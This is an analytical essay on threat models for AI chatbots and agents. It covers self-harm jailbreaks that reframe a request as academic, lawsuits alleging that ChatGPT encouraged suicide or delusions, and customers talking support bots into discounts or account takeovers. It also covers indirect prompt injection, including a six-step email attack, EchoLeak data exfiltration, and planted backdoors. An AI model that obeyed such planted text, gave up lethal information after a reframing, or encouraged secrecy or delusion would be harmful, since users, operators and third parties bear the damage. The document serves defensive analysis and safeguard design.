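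A thriller in which a chemist recites a real synthesis for a nerve agent can cause harm, because a reader can copy the recipe out of the story. The developer should apply the same rule as it would if the user asked for the synthesis directly. Likewise, an answer that the model would give to a direct question doesn't become dangerous when a character delivers it. The novelist still gets most of what he needs, because the chemist only has to sound competent, and the quantities can be wrong or missing.

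The test is hardest to apply to vulnerable people, because a frame can hurt them in two ways. Someone who intends to harm themselves may use a story or an essay as a pretext to ask for information. That information is just as dangerous without the frame, so the test works as it does for the chemist. But the frame can also cause the harm itself, when the user has stopped treating it as fiction. Removing the frame might then remove much of the harm, and someone applying the test hastily would class the conversation with the pirate story. The assessment should therefore start with whether a real person is coming to harm, and then consider whether the frame is hiding the harm or causing it.

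The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, illustrates the second possibility. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. A separate suit on behalf of her estate alleges that the chatbot convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". If these allegations are true, he didn't need to bypass any safeguards, because the chatbot reinforced a story he already believed. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to continue alongside the other one, reasoning that whether the chatbot's encouragement of delusions caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. A threat model should also separate these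 two harms, because the own-session argument doesn't cover the harm to the mother.

### A study of self-harm prompts

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested whether chatbots would keep refusing after a user had announced an intention to harm themselves and then reframed the conversation as academic discussion. No character was involved, but the mechanism is probably the same as in role-play. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives claims of an educational or research purpose as its examples of competing objectives.

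The researchers wrote two scripts by hand, one with nine prompts on self-harm and one with eleven on suicide. Each script opened with a direct request that made the user's intention plain. Later prompts presented the same request as hypothetical or academic and asked for more and more detail. The user never took back the original statement. The researchers ran the scripts on six services: ChatGPT with GPT-4o (paid and free), Perplexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi. They adjusted the wording slightly for some services and stopped when a chatbot consistently declined. A practising doctor then reviewed the answers to confirm that the information could be lethal.

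Four of the six services failed on the self-harm script. Two of those four, the paid ChatGPT and Perplexity, also failed on the suicide script. They gave detailed information and adapted it to a particular person, a few turns after the user had stated an intention to die. The free ChatGPT and Pi kept refusing on both scripts and directed the user to help.

The exact number of services that failed is uncertain. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no formal threshold for failure. They counted Claude as failing on self-harm although, by their own description, it named no explicit methods and stayed at a general academic level. Their introduction says that five services failed at least one script, but their results show four. The comparison between the two versions of ChatGPT is also less reliable because the free sessions switched to another model once they reached the usage limit. Developers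 have since replaced the main models in the test. The failures of the paid ChatGPT and Perplexity are still hard to dismiss, since any reader of those conversations would have known what the user had said at the start.

Schoene and Canca suggest that the model either lost track of the earlier statement or gave more weight to the academic framing. They think the first is unlikely because the model retained other information. In both cases, the safeguard responded to the latest description of the request and did not account for earlier information about the person.

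Schoene and Canca also address the objection that the information is available anyway. Much of it is in research databases, but it is harder to find and understand there, and it isn't tailored to the reader. A model that removes these obstacles gives modest help to someone who has months to plan a crime, but it may greatly help someone acting on an impulse. They point to research on suicide prevention which suggests that distraction and delay between the thought and the act can remove the danger. If so, a safeguard that only slows a person down is useful, even if a patient attacker would get past it.

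### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), a summary of the 39-page complaint, also lists a claim of deceptive business practices.

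According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it within months. The family alleges that the chatbot made him dependent on it, gave him explicit instructions, and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had ample warning. Automated checks flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

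OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's own "misuse" and "improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Thubron reports that the company pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. It argued that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people around him ignored his cries for help. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*, on a Russian technology site, adds that the company claimed he had circumvented its protective measures and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times over nine months. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the reply "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

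Outsiders can't settle the dispute over circumvention, because the chat logs that OpenAI cites are under seal. Even if OpenAI is right about it, the own-session argument fits this case poorly. Under that argument, a person who bypasses a safeguard has accepted the consequences, but the 16-year-old, by his family's account, wanted someone to stop him. The terms of service don't help much either, because a ban on asking for advice about suicide applies mainly to people who are thinking about suicide, the same people OpenAI built the crisis response for. Such a term doesn't make these users safer, and whether it limits the company's liability is for the court to decide.

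News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safety training can weaken over a long exchange. A model might point a user to a hotline at first but fail to do so much later. If safeguards can weaken through ordinary use, "circumvention" could describe anything from a deliberate trick to continuing a conversation.

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with other suits alleging that ChatGPT caused severe mental health harm. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in all, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Most recently, on 4 August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco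 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A year after the Raines filed, the case was still in preparation and the allegations on both sides remained untested.

### Adults, minors and people in crisis

People who defend adults' autonomy have a serious point. Adults can buy books about suicide, and many, including nurses, novelists and people who have lost a relative, have good reasons to ask about it. A chatbot that answers every mention of death with a helpline number is useless to them and may seem cold to someone who only wants to talk. Schoene and Canca want stronger safeguards but accept that strict limits on this information will conflict with legitimate uses.

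The obvious compromise is to set different rules for users under 18. According to Thubron, after the Raine suit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and a month later it relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics. There are good reasons to treat minors differently, since the law already limits their ability to consent in many riskier matters.

However, a rule based on age alone misses many of the people at risk. The plaintiffs' motion to coordinate the California cases described five that involved a death. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, two of the people who died were 16 and 17, and the other three were 23, 26 and 48. The motion is one side's account, and five cases are too few for a statistic, but they show that a rule for minors would leave out some adults who are also at risk.

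The argument from autonomy is strongest when someone has made a settled choice that they understand. A crisis may pass within hours, and a person in one may want two incompatible things, as Adam Raine allegedly did. Protecting people in that state doesn't require assuming that adults in general can't judge their own interests, but it does require some way to recognise the state. The best objection from defenders of autonomy is that a model can't diagnose anyone. If it treats every sad user as incapable, it will insult many people, and some will move to a service with fewer safeguards.

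Schoene and Canca argue that once a user discloses an imminent intention to harm themselves or others, the model should switch to a protective mode that is hard to undo. Reframing the request should not be enough to end it. They distinguish reframing from explaining that the first message was a misunderstanding, but they leave open what should count as a sufficient explanation. A novelist who starts with the plot and never announces an intention to die would not trigger the protective mode, but someone who made a dark joke would, and would find the model frustrating to use for a while.

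The researchers acknowledge an obvious weakness in the proposal. If a user hides the intention from the start, the model has nothing to react to. This would make the safeguard almost useless against a person trying to build a weapon, who has every reason to lie, but people in crisis often disclose what they intend. Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, by his family's count. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a boy whose conversations about Stoic philosophy led over three months to darker subjects. His parents say he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. A safeguard that depends on honesty can protect users like these, even though any competent attacker would defeat it.

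### Age checks, crisis responses and long conversations

An age check lets a developer apply stricter defaults to minors without imposing them on everyone. Oregon's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company had no effective check for years. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports the state's claim that, until August 2026, children under 13 could open an account without verifying their age or alerting a parent, and older children could join without confirmed parental permission. Eight other states had sued the company in October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes those suits as alleging serious risks to children "and other vulnerable users". An age check will not identify those other users.

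Knowing a user's age helps little unless it changes what the model does. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had recorded Adam's age, and the Habib family alleges that it had information that Mathias was 15. If they are right, a better age check would have added no information in either case.

Crisis responses apply to users of any age and are fairly easy to test. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, assessed a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in October 2026 and rated it an "unacceptable risk". According to Freedom Bunker's report on Oregon's complaint, the testers used more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and a quarter of the time the chatbot offered no resource, not even general medical advice. Oregon cites the test to win a lawsuit, and the overall figure doesn't show how serious each prompt was, but offering a hotline number is about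 the least a crisis response can do.

Giving a helpline number is also far from sufficient. If OpenAI's count is correct, ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A model that gives the number and then answers the dangerous question would pass a test that checks only for the number. A better test would also check whether the model withheld the dangerous information, and kept withholding it after the user reframed the request, as Schoene and Canca did.

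Long conversations need separate checks. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes part of the weakness to training, because developers at the time had included few many-turn dialogues in their safety data. More of this data should help, but a system that judges each message separately will still miss a gradual decline. A check on the whole conversation can take an early disclosure into account after the topic changes, and over several weeks it can detect a trend like the one in the Raine complaint. The hobbyist and the person in crisis differ most in how a long conversation should be read. Twenty turns about dying are a reason for more caution, but a hobbyist's goading over the same length suggests that he knows what he is doing.

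If the family's figures in the Raine case are accurate, the system flagged hundreds of messages, but the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when a message is flagged. They could stop the role-play, withhold a class of information for the rest of the conversation, or pass the exchange to a trained person.

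It could also alert someone who knows the user. The Habib family complains that ChatGPT never warned them during those 23 days. Their complaint is hard to answer when the user is a 15-year-old who has asked about ending his life. Such an alert would be much more intrusive for an adult, and a teenager who expects the chatbot to tell his parents may stop confiding in it without confiding in anyone else. A developer could reserve such alerts for minors and for explicit, recent statements of intent, and tell young users about this policy beforehand.

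Operators of companion and game products ask the model to stay in character, so their system prompts should also say when it must stop, for instance when a player talks about hurting himself in terms that don't belong to the game. Operators are well placed to write this instruction because they know the story and can tell a scripted death from a real threat. But an operator that profits from long, intense conversations may prefer not to interrupt them, so the developer should also make leaving the role in a crisis one of the rules that no operator can switch off.

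## Customers who turn a product against its operator

When a customer talks a retailer's chatbot into a discount, the retailer bears the cost without having agreed to it, so the own-session argument doesn't apply. The retailer can try to make the model better at refusing, and it can also tighten the model's permissions (what the surrounding software lets the model read and do) so that less depends on refusal. The better choice depends on what the customer wants.

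### Embarrassing output

In January 2024 a customer of the parcel firm DPD, who couldn't get help with a missing parcel, got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. The exchange amused him and drew a large audience when he posted it online. It embarrassed DPD, which switched off the AI part of its chat.

Restricting a chatbot's permissions hardly helps here, because it has to be able to write text. Better refusals and a swearing filter would prevent some of these incidents, but a company can also be embarrassed by an exploit that never happened. In 2026 a claim spread online that users had got McDonald's support assistant to debug code. A source told Fast Company (*No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*) that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fakes. Chipotle said that a similar post about its bot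 was Photoshopped, and that the bot doesn't use generative AI.

Bad publicity does not require an attacker either. In 2025 the support bot at Cursor, a coding software company, invented a company policy. Fortune quoted Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who blamed the company partly for letting users think the bot was a person.

### Promises and discounts

When a chatbot can only write messages, a customer who persuades it to make an offer gains something only if the operator honours it. The Decoder reported that users got a ChatGPT-powered chatbot at an American Chevrolet dealership to offer cars at very low prices, and that the dealership's chat then went offline.

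A small British business came closer to losing money in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a customer persuaded its chatbot to give 25% off, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order for £8,000. The owner said he would lose thousands on materials alone. When he tried to cancel, the customer threatened to take him to small claims court. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, adds that the bargaining took about an hour and that the owner eventually refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Both accounts rely on the owner's Reddit post.

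The owner would have avoided the argument if the model had refused to bargain. The checkout rejected the discount code because the chatbot had no authority to issue one, but the customer got around this by paying a deposit and typing the code into the comments on his order. The owner could close that gap by having the checkout calculate every price and telling customers that only the checkout price counts.

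Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested how readily models make such concessions, using 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The models had no tools and Zhang scored only their first reply, so the results measure how often a model agrees to an improper request, not how often a customer gets the money.

The best-known case on liability, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, involved no jailbreak. In November 2022, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to *AI Gone Wild*, an account of the case by the law firm Manatt, the chatbot told him to buy a regular ticket and claim a partial refund within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia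 rejected this in 2024 and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) puts the award at C$812.02.

Hinojosa would go further and hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, even when the chat carries a disclaimer, under the doctrine of apparent authority, which depends on what a company led a reasonable customer to believe. Even under her approach, someone who has spent an hour pushing a discount up to 80% has a weaker claim than Moffatt did, because he has good reason to doubt that the shop agreed to it. *Moffatt* is a single decision about a small sum, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. Still, it suggests that an operator's legal exposure comes mainly from honest customers who receive wrong answers, and resistance to jailbreaks does not prevent those answers.

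### Free use of the model

Some customers only want a general-purpose chatbot without paying for a subscription, and the operator pays for the computing they use. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do work unrelated to shopping. Users on Reddit claimed that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude and that they could get past a simple keyword filter meant to keep it on topic.

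Rufus also shows how poorly refusals can separate permitted requests from forbidden ones. In one exchange it declined to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. The chemicals are a matter for the developer's rules, but the operator can limit its computing bill by capping the number and length of answers per customer, without having to decide whether a question about wood glue, for example, counts as shopping.

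### The system prompt

Companies disagree about whether extracting a system prompt is an attack. In a post about the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt are not cybersecurity risks and that the company does not intend to prevent them. Anthropic publishes these prompts itself. Under its 2023 criteria for bug reports, Google accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted text contained sensitive information.

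The two positions are compatible. Anthropic was writing about its own prompts, which it had already decided to make public, whereas a retailer's prompt might contain a supplier's prices or a database password. If it does, the retailer was wrong to include them, because the model needs to read the prompt to do its job, and a user can get it to repeat anything it can read. The user might get the text in translation or a few words at a time, and a filter that looks for the exact wording would miss both.

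The best argument for keeping a prompt secret is that its rules help an attacker plan. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker that read an airline's policy and worked out which lies would get around it. For example, it might claim that the airline had cancelled a flight when the customer had changed his plans. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who asked for the same forbidden things without a strategy and 35% for the DAN persona prompt. The automated attacker also planned its conversations in advance, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from reading the policy.

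Keeping the prompt secret might slow some attackers down, but most shops have to publish their returns policy anyway. An airline would gain more from checking whether it had cancelled a customer's flight. An operator may still want to stop competitors from copying a prompt that took months to write, and an instruction not to reveal it will deter casual copying. But the operator should write the prompt assuming that someone will publish it, and keep passwords and valid discount codes in software that the model cannot read.

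### Other customers' data

A customer who obtains someone else's address or order history can use it for fraud or harassment. The operator may have to notify the people affected and may lose them as customers. Instructing the model to withhold records from strangers is poor protection, because the instruction has to work every time.

Nakash and colleagues tested a similar rule in a simulated shop, where the model had to authenticate a customer before taking sensitive actions on an account. Their attacker got GPT-4o to break it in 6.7% of attempts, and the rate reached 46.7% with Qwen2.5-70B, an open-weight model. Both models are old by now, but even the lower figure would be too high for a shop. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

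$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.067$ and $n = 10$, this is about 50%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some requests will fail however often a customer repeats them. But the customer can also vary the request, and earlier failed attempts don't make a chatbot more cautious in a new conversation.

Permissions solve most of this problem. When a customer logs in, the software can give the model access to only that customer's records. This doesn't work for account recovery, where the customer needs help because he can't log in.

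### Actions in the operator's systems

Meta's support assistant for Instagram could help locked-out users reset their passwords. From about 17 April 2026 until the end of May, attackers used it to take over other people's accounts by asking it to send the reset code to an email address the attackers controlled. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the accounts as "potentially" compromised, so some of those people may not have lost control of theirs.

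According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers resold short, sought-after usernames, two of which were reportedly worth over $1 million together. Meta had to shut down the tool, but account holders bore much of the loss.

The Decoder calls the incident a prompt injection. But Meta said that the tool had worked as intended and that a bug in separate code had failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta has an interest in describing its AI as sound. If its explanation is right, though, the attackers had little need to jailbreak anything, because the model was working as intended and the software behind it never rejected the address. Security engineers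 call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program with more authority than they have to use that authority on their behalf. Meta plans to check the address before any reset, which would work even if the model accepted every false claim an attacker made.

The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that a hacker moved about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok, that 80% of it was returned, and that the wallet service stopped executing commands found in Grok's replies.

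Such incidents don't show how often a current model would break a rule it has been given. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated shop with 33 tools and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol played customers who wanted forbidden refunds and account changes. Each had a plausible story and a series of tactics to try after a refusal, but none had seen the policy. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of these conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the assistant, in 36%. These failures include conversations where the assistant refused the forbidden request but didn't complete a permitted alternative, so the rate of forbidden actions alone could be lower.

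The failure rates rose to between 42% and 51% when the customer first asked for help with an unrelated, legitimate task. Resending the policy just before the attack didn't help either of the two models the researchers tried it on. An operator who responds to an incident by repeating the rule in the system prompt may therefore gain very little.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried two checks on the assistant's actions. The first was ordinary code that compared each proposed action with the policy and the shop's records. It reduced the average failure rate across six models from 39% to 31%, but Opus 4.8's fell only from 28% to 27%. The second had another model read the whole conversation and reduced the average to 30%.

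These gains are modest, and they suggest that not every check in code will solve the problem. The code could miss violations that were evident only from the conversation. But it harmed honest customers less than the second model did. One measure credits an assistant for refusing an attack only to the extent that it also completes matching legitimate requests. On that measure, the code raised the average score by 8.6 points. The second model raised the average by 2.0 points but lowered the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

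### A shop assistant with and without refunds

Suppose the furniture retailer starts with an assistant that uses its public catalogue and returns policy to answer questions. The retailer later lets the assistant issue refunds of up to £50 per order without staff approval.

| | Answers questions only | Can also refund up to £50 per order |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can reach | Public information | Public information, the logged-in customer's orders and the refund tool |
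| What a manipulative customer can get | Rude text, free answers, a promise the checkout ignores | All of that, and up to £50 per order |
| What limits the loss | A cap on use, and prices set by the checkout | The same, plus a refund limit in the payment software |
| Value of better refusals | Small | Moderate, for claims that no record can settle |

Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a month, and customers try to get an undeserved refund on 1% of them. If 30% of these attempts succeed, roughly the failure rate that Hashemi Rad and colleagues measured, the shop loses 30 refunds of £50, or £1,500 a month. Without the limit, and with an average refund of £400, it would lose £12,000. Training or instructions that halved the success rate would save £750 a month with the limit and £6,000 without it.

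The payment software has to enforce the limit, because a customer can talk the model out of a limit that is only in the system prompt. The software should apply the limit to the total refunded on each order, so that a customer can't collect £50 ten times. It should also pay only to the original card, so that someone who gets into another customer's account can't collect the money. A monthly ceiling on refunds across the whole shop is also sensible. If a successful trick spread online and customers tried it on 10% of orders, the loss would rise to £15,000, even if every refund were within the limit.

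Some claims will still depend on the customer's word. The retailer's records show whether a chair has been returned, but not whether it was delivered with a scratched leg. The assistant will sometimes pay a liar £50, as a junior employee would. The retailer can send larger claims to a member of staff who asks for a photograph.

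## Content planted by third parties

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. NIST also calls this attack "agent hijacking", a name that fits when the model can act as well as write. The user has asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's email, and neither the user nor the operator knows that the instructions are there. By contrast, a customer who argues a shop's chatbot into a refund writes his own messages, and the shop knows whose account they came from.

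The own-session argument doesn't apply here, because the people who suffer the consequences never chose the input. The operator also loses some of its usual remedies. A retailer can close the account of a customer who keeps demanding improper refunds, but it can't do this to someone who plants text on a web page. The attacker is limited too, because he usually can't see the conversation and can't reply if the model doesn't comply at first. The operator is a victim, but it bears some responsibility that the user does not, because it decided what the model may read and what the model may do afterwards.

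Greshake and colleagues published an early account of this attack in 2023 and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, among other systems. They argued that applications blur the line between data and instructions when they feed outside text to a language model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues credit them and Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with formalizing the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

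### From a planted email to a missed deadline

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, held with several developers and with British and American government institutes. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker wants the user to miss a contract deadline. The attack has six steps:

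1. The attacker gets a message into the inbox. He needs the user's address and a message that passes the spam filter. In the scenario, he sends a fake marketing email.
2. The user asks for something that makes the assistant open the message. The attacker can't control when this happens, but most people who have a mail assistant will ask it to read their mail.
3. The mail tool returns the text of the messages, and the software puts it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.
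4. The model follows the planted text, which tells it to mark the email about the deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attacker needs persuasive wording, and he has to know or guess that such an email exists.
5. The assistant marks the email as read. It needs permission to change the inbox, and software that doesn't ask the user first.
6. The user reads a normal-looking summary and doesn't check the inbox.

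A defender can interrupt the attack at any of these steps, and only the fourth depends on the model's judgement.

The competition made the fourth step easier than usual because participants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* instead assumes an attacker with no knowledge of the conversation, so a malicious email has to work across many conversation histories to score well.

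### Instructions that look ordinary

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests with harmful content. A request to mark an email as read has none, so developers don't train models to refuse it. The assistant should obey this request when it comes from the user, and it is a problem here only because a third party wrote it.

Most of the target actions Dziemian and colleagues chose were closely related to the agent's task but clearly against the user's wishes. An attacker may likewise want a file forwarded or an invoice paid, which people ask their assistants to do every day.

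An attacker needs a jailbreak as well as an injection only when they want something that the model would refuse to do for its own user, such as writing malware. Some attacks fall in between, as in another of the competition's scenarios, where a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and the attacker wants it to insert a backdoor (a hidden way into the software). A model might well refuse if the planted text described the change honestly, so the attacker has good reason to present it as part of the repair. The attack then relies on misleading the model about what the code is for, rather than on persuading it to break a rule.

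Training against planted content therefore has to teach a model whose instructions to follow. OpenAI tests this under the name "instruction hierarchy". According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the two scores cover comparable attempts, indirect injections succeeded a few hundred times as often as direct ones.

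This kind of training is difficult because, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found, models infer the source of a passage partly from its style. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter has warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A model also can't ignore every instruction in what it reads, because a user may ask it to follow the installation steps on a web page or do what a colleague asks in an email.

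### Where outside text gets in

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) attribute many of the security problems of AI agents to their constant interaction with third-party servers. Some of the channels are less obvious than a web page:

| Channel | Who can write in it | What the planted text might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers and anyone who can leave a comment | A payment, or a favourable mention in a summary |
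| Email | Anyone who has the address | Other messages from the same mailbox |
| Shared documents | Anyone who can edit the file or send one | The contents of the user's other files |
| Tool results | Whoever fills in the fields that a tool returns, such as customers who write reviews | A harmful use of the agent's next tool |
| Memory | Whoever wrote the text that the assistant saved earlier | Influence over later sessions |
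| Group chats | Every member, including people the user has never met | Details from the user's private chats |
| CVs | The applicant | A better rating than the applicant deserves |

Researchers can already find planted instructions in bulk on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches, by Google and by the security company Forcepoint. Google searched a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, covering sites such as blogs and forums but not social media. Some of the instructions were pranks ("Tweet like a bird"), and others were helpful, such as telling readers of an AI summary to check the facts themselves. The malicious ones were meant to manipulate search results, steal API keys or delete files. Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments.

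Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the starting number is unstated. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. The figures show that people are trying the attack, but not how often it works, because they count planted instructions, and an agent that obeys one leaves no trace on the page.

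A model's memory can carry planted text into later sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "memory poisoning" among the problems developers still have to work on.

CVs differ from most of the other channels because the attacker doesn't need the model to use a tool. An applicant who hides an instruction in his CV only wants the model to give him a higher score. The employer then interviews him instead of a better candidate, who never learns why they weren't chosen.

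### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions get Copilot to put internal data into a web address, which the employee's software then contacts automatically. Cross describes the attack as needing no user interaction, which is true in that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

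The software that displayed Copilot's answer sent the data to strangers, so the attack didn't require Copilot to have a tool for doing so. An operator who listed only the agent's official tools would have missed this route.

Microsoft also had warning of the general problem. According to an expert quoted by ReversingLabs, Rehberger had shown in 2024 that outsiders could attack the same product through email and documents, including with text hidden from human readers. The expert also says that Microsoft used nearly this scenario when it introduced Prompt Shields, a filter for indirect injections, that year. The product remained vulnerable despite the warning and the filter.

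### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak had the three features that Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in the same month: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone whose text it reads. If any one is missing, an attacker can't use planted text to steal private data, even if the text misleads the model.

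Meta published a similar rule in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: (a) it processes untrustworthy input, (b) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (c) it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does.

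The rules differ in their last condition. Willison's covers only ways of sending data out, while Meta's also covers deleting a file, paying a bill or marking an email as read.

| | Summariser without tools | Mail agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The page it summarises | Any incoming message | Public bug reports, downloaded code, web pages |
| Private data | Only what the user pastes in | The whole mailbox | Unpublished code and the developer's passwords and keys |
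| A way to send data out | None, if the display doesn't load links or images | Sending mail | An internet connection |
| Power to change things | None | Deleting, sorting and sending mail | Editing files and running commands |
| Lethal trifecta | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| Rule of Two | Satisfied | Requires supervision | Requires supervision |

Both rules lead to the same conclusion about all three systems. Forcepoint similarly rated a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and an agent that can send email, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. NVIDIA researchers showed at a security conference in August 2025 that a coding agent acting with enough autonomy on untrusted data could run an attacker's code on the developer's machine.

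The rules give different results if the operator lets the mail agent read and sort messages but not send any, and the agent's display loads nothing from outside. The trifecta is then incomplete, so the agent can't leak the mailbox. It can still mark the deadline email as read, so the attack in Dziemian and colleagues' scenario still works. Meta's rule covers this case because sorting mail counts as changing something.

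Meta's rule has its own gap. A coding agent that works on public code without any passwords has only two of the properties: it reads untrusted content and can edit files. Planted text could still make it insert a backdoor, which would harm everyone who later installs the software. Willison raised this objection in general terms in November 2025, when he wrote that untrusted input and the power to change things are harmful enough together, even without private data. An exception for this pair would improve the rule, even though it would make the rule harder to remember.

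The rules don't cover two other cases. A CV screener reads untrusted text and private data but may have no tools, so it passes both tests. An applicant can still corrupt its ratings, which a manager or someone else's software then turns into decisions. Meta's rule also applies to one session at a time, so it can miss an attack carried between sessions in an agent's memory. An agent could read a planted page in a session without private data, save a note, and act on the note in a session where it has the user's files but reads nothing from outside. The operator has to treat the saved note as untrusted content too.

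### Measured success rates

Gray Swan's competition gives the most detailed public account of how often these attacks succeed. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't mention it in its final answer, since users seldom read the log of what an agent did. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

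These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counted every chat, even those where a participant was only trying something out, and 3.2% of these attempts succeeded overall. Participants formally submitted about 67,600 attacks for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A different Gray Swan test used only attacks that it considered very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack of this kind worked against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, about nine times the model's rate in the competition.

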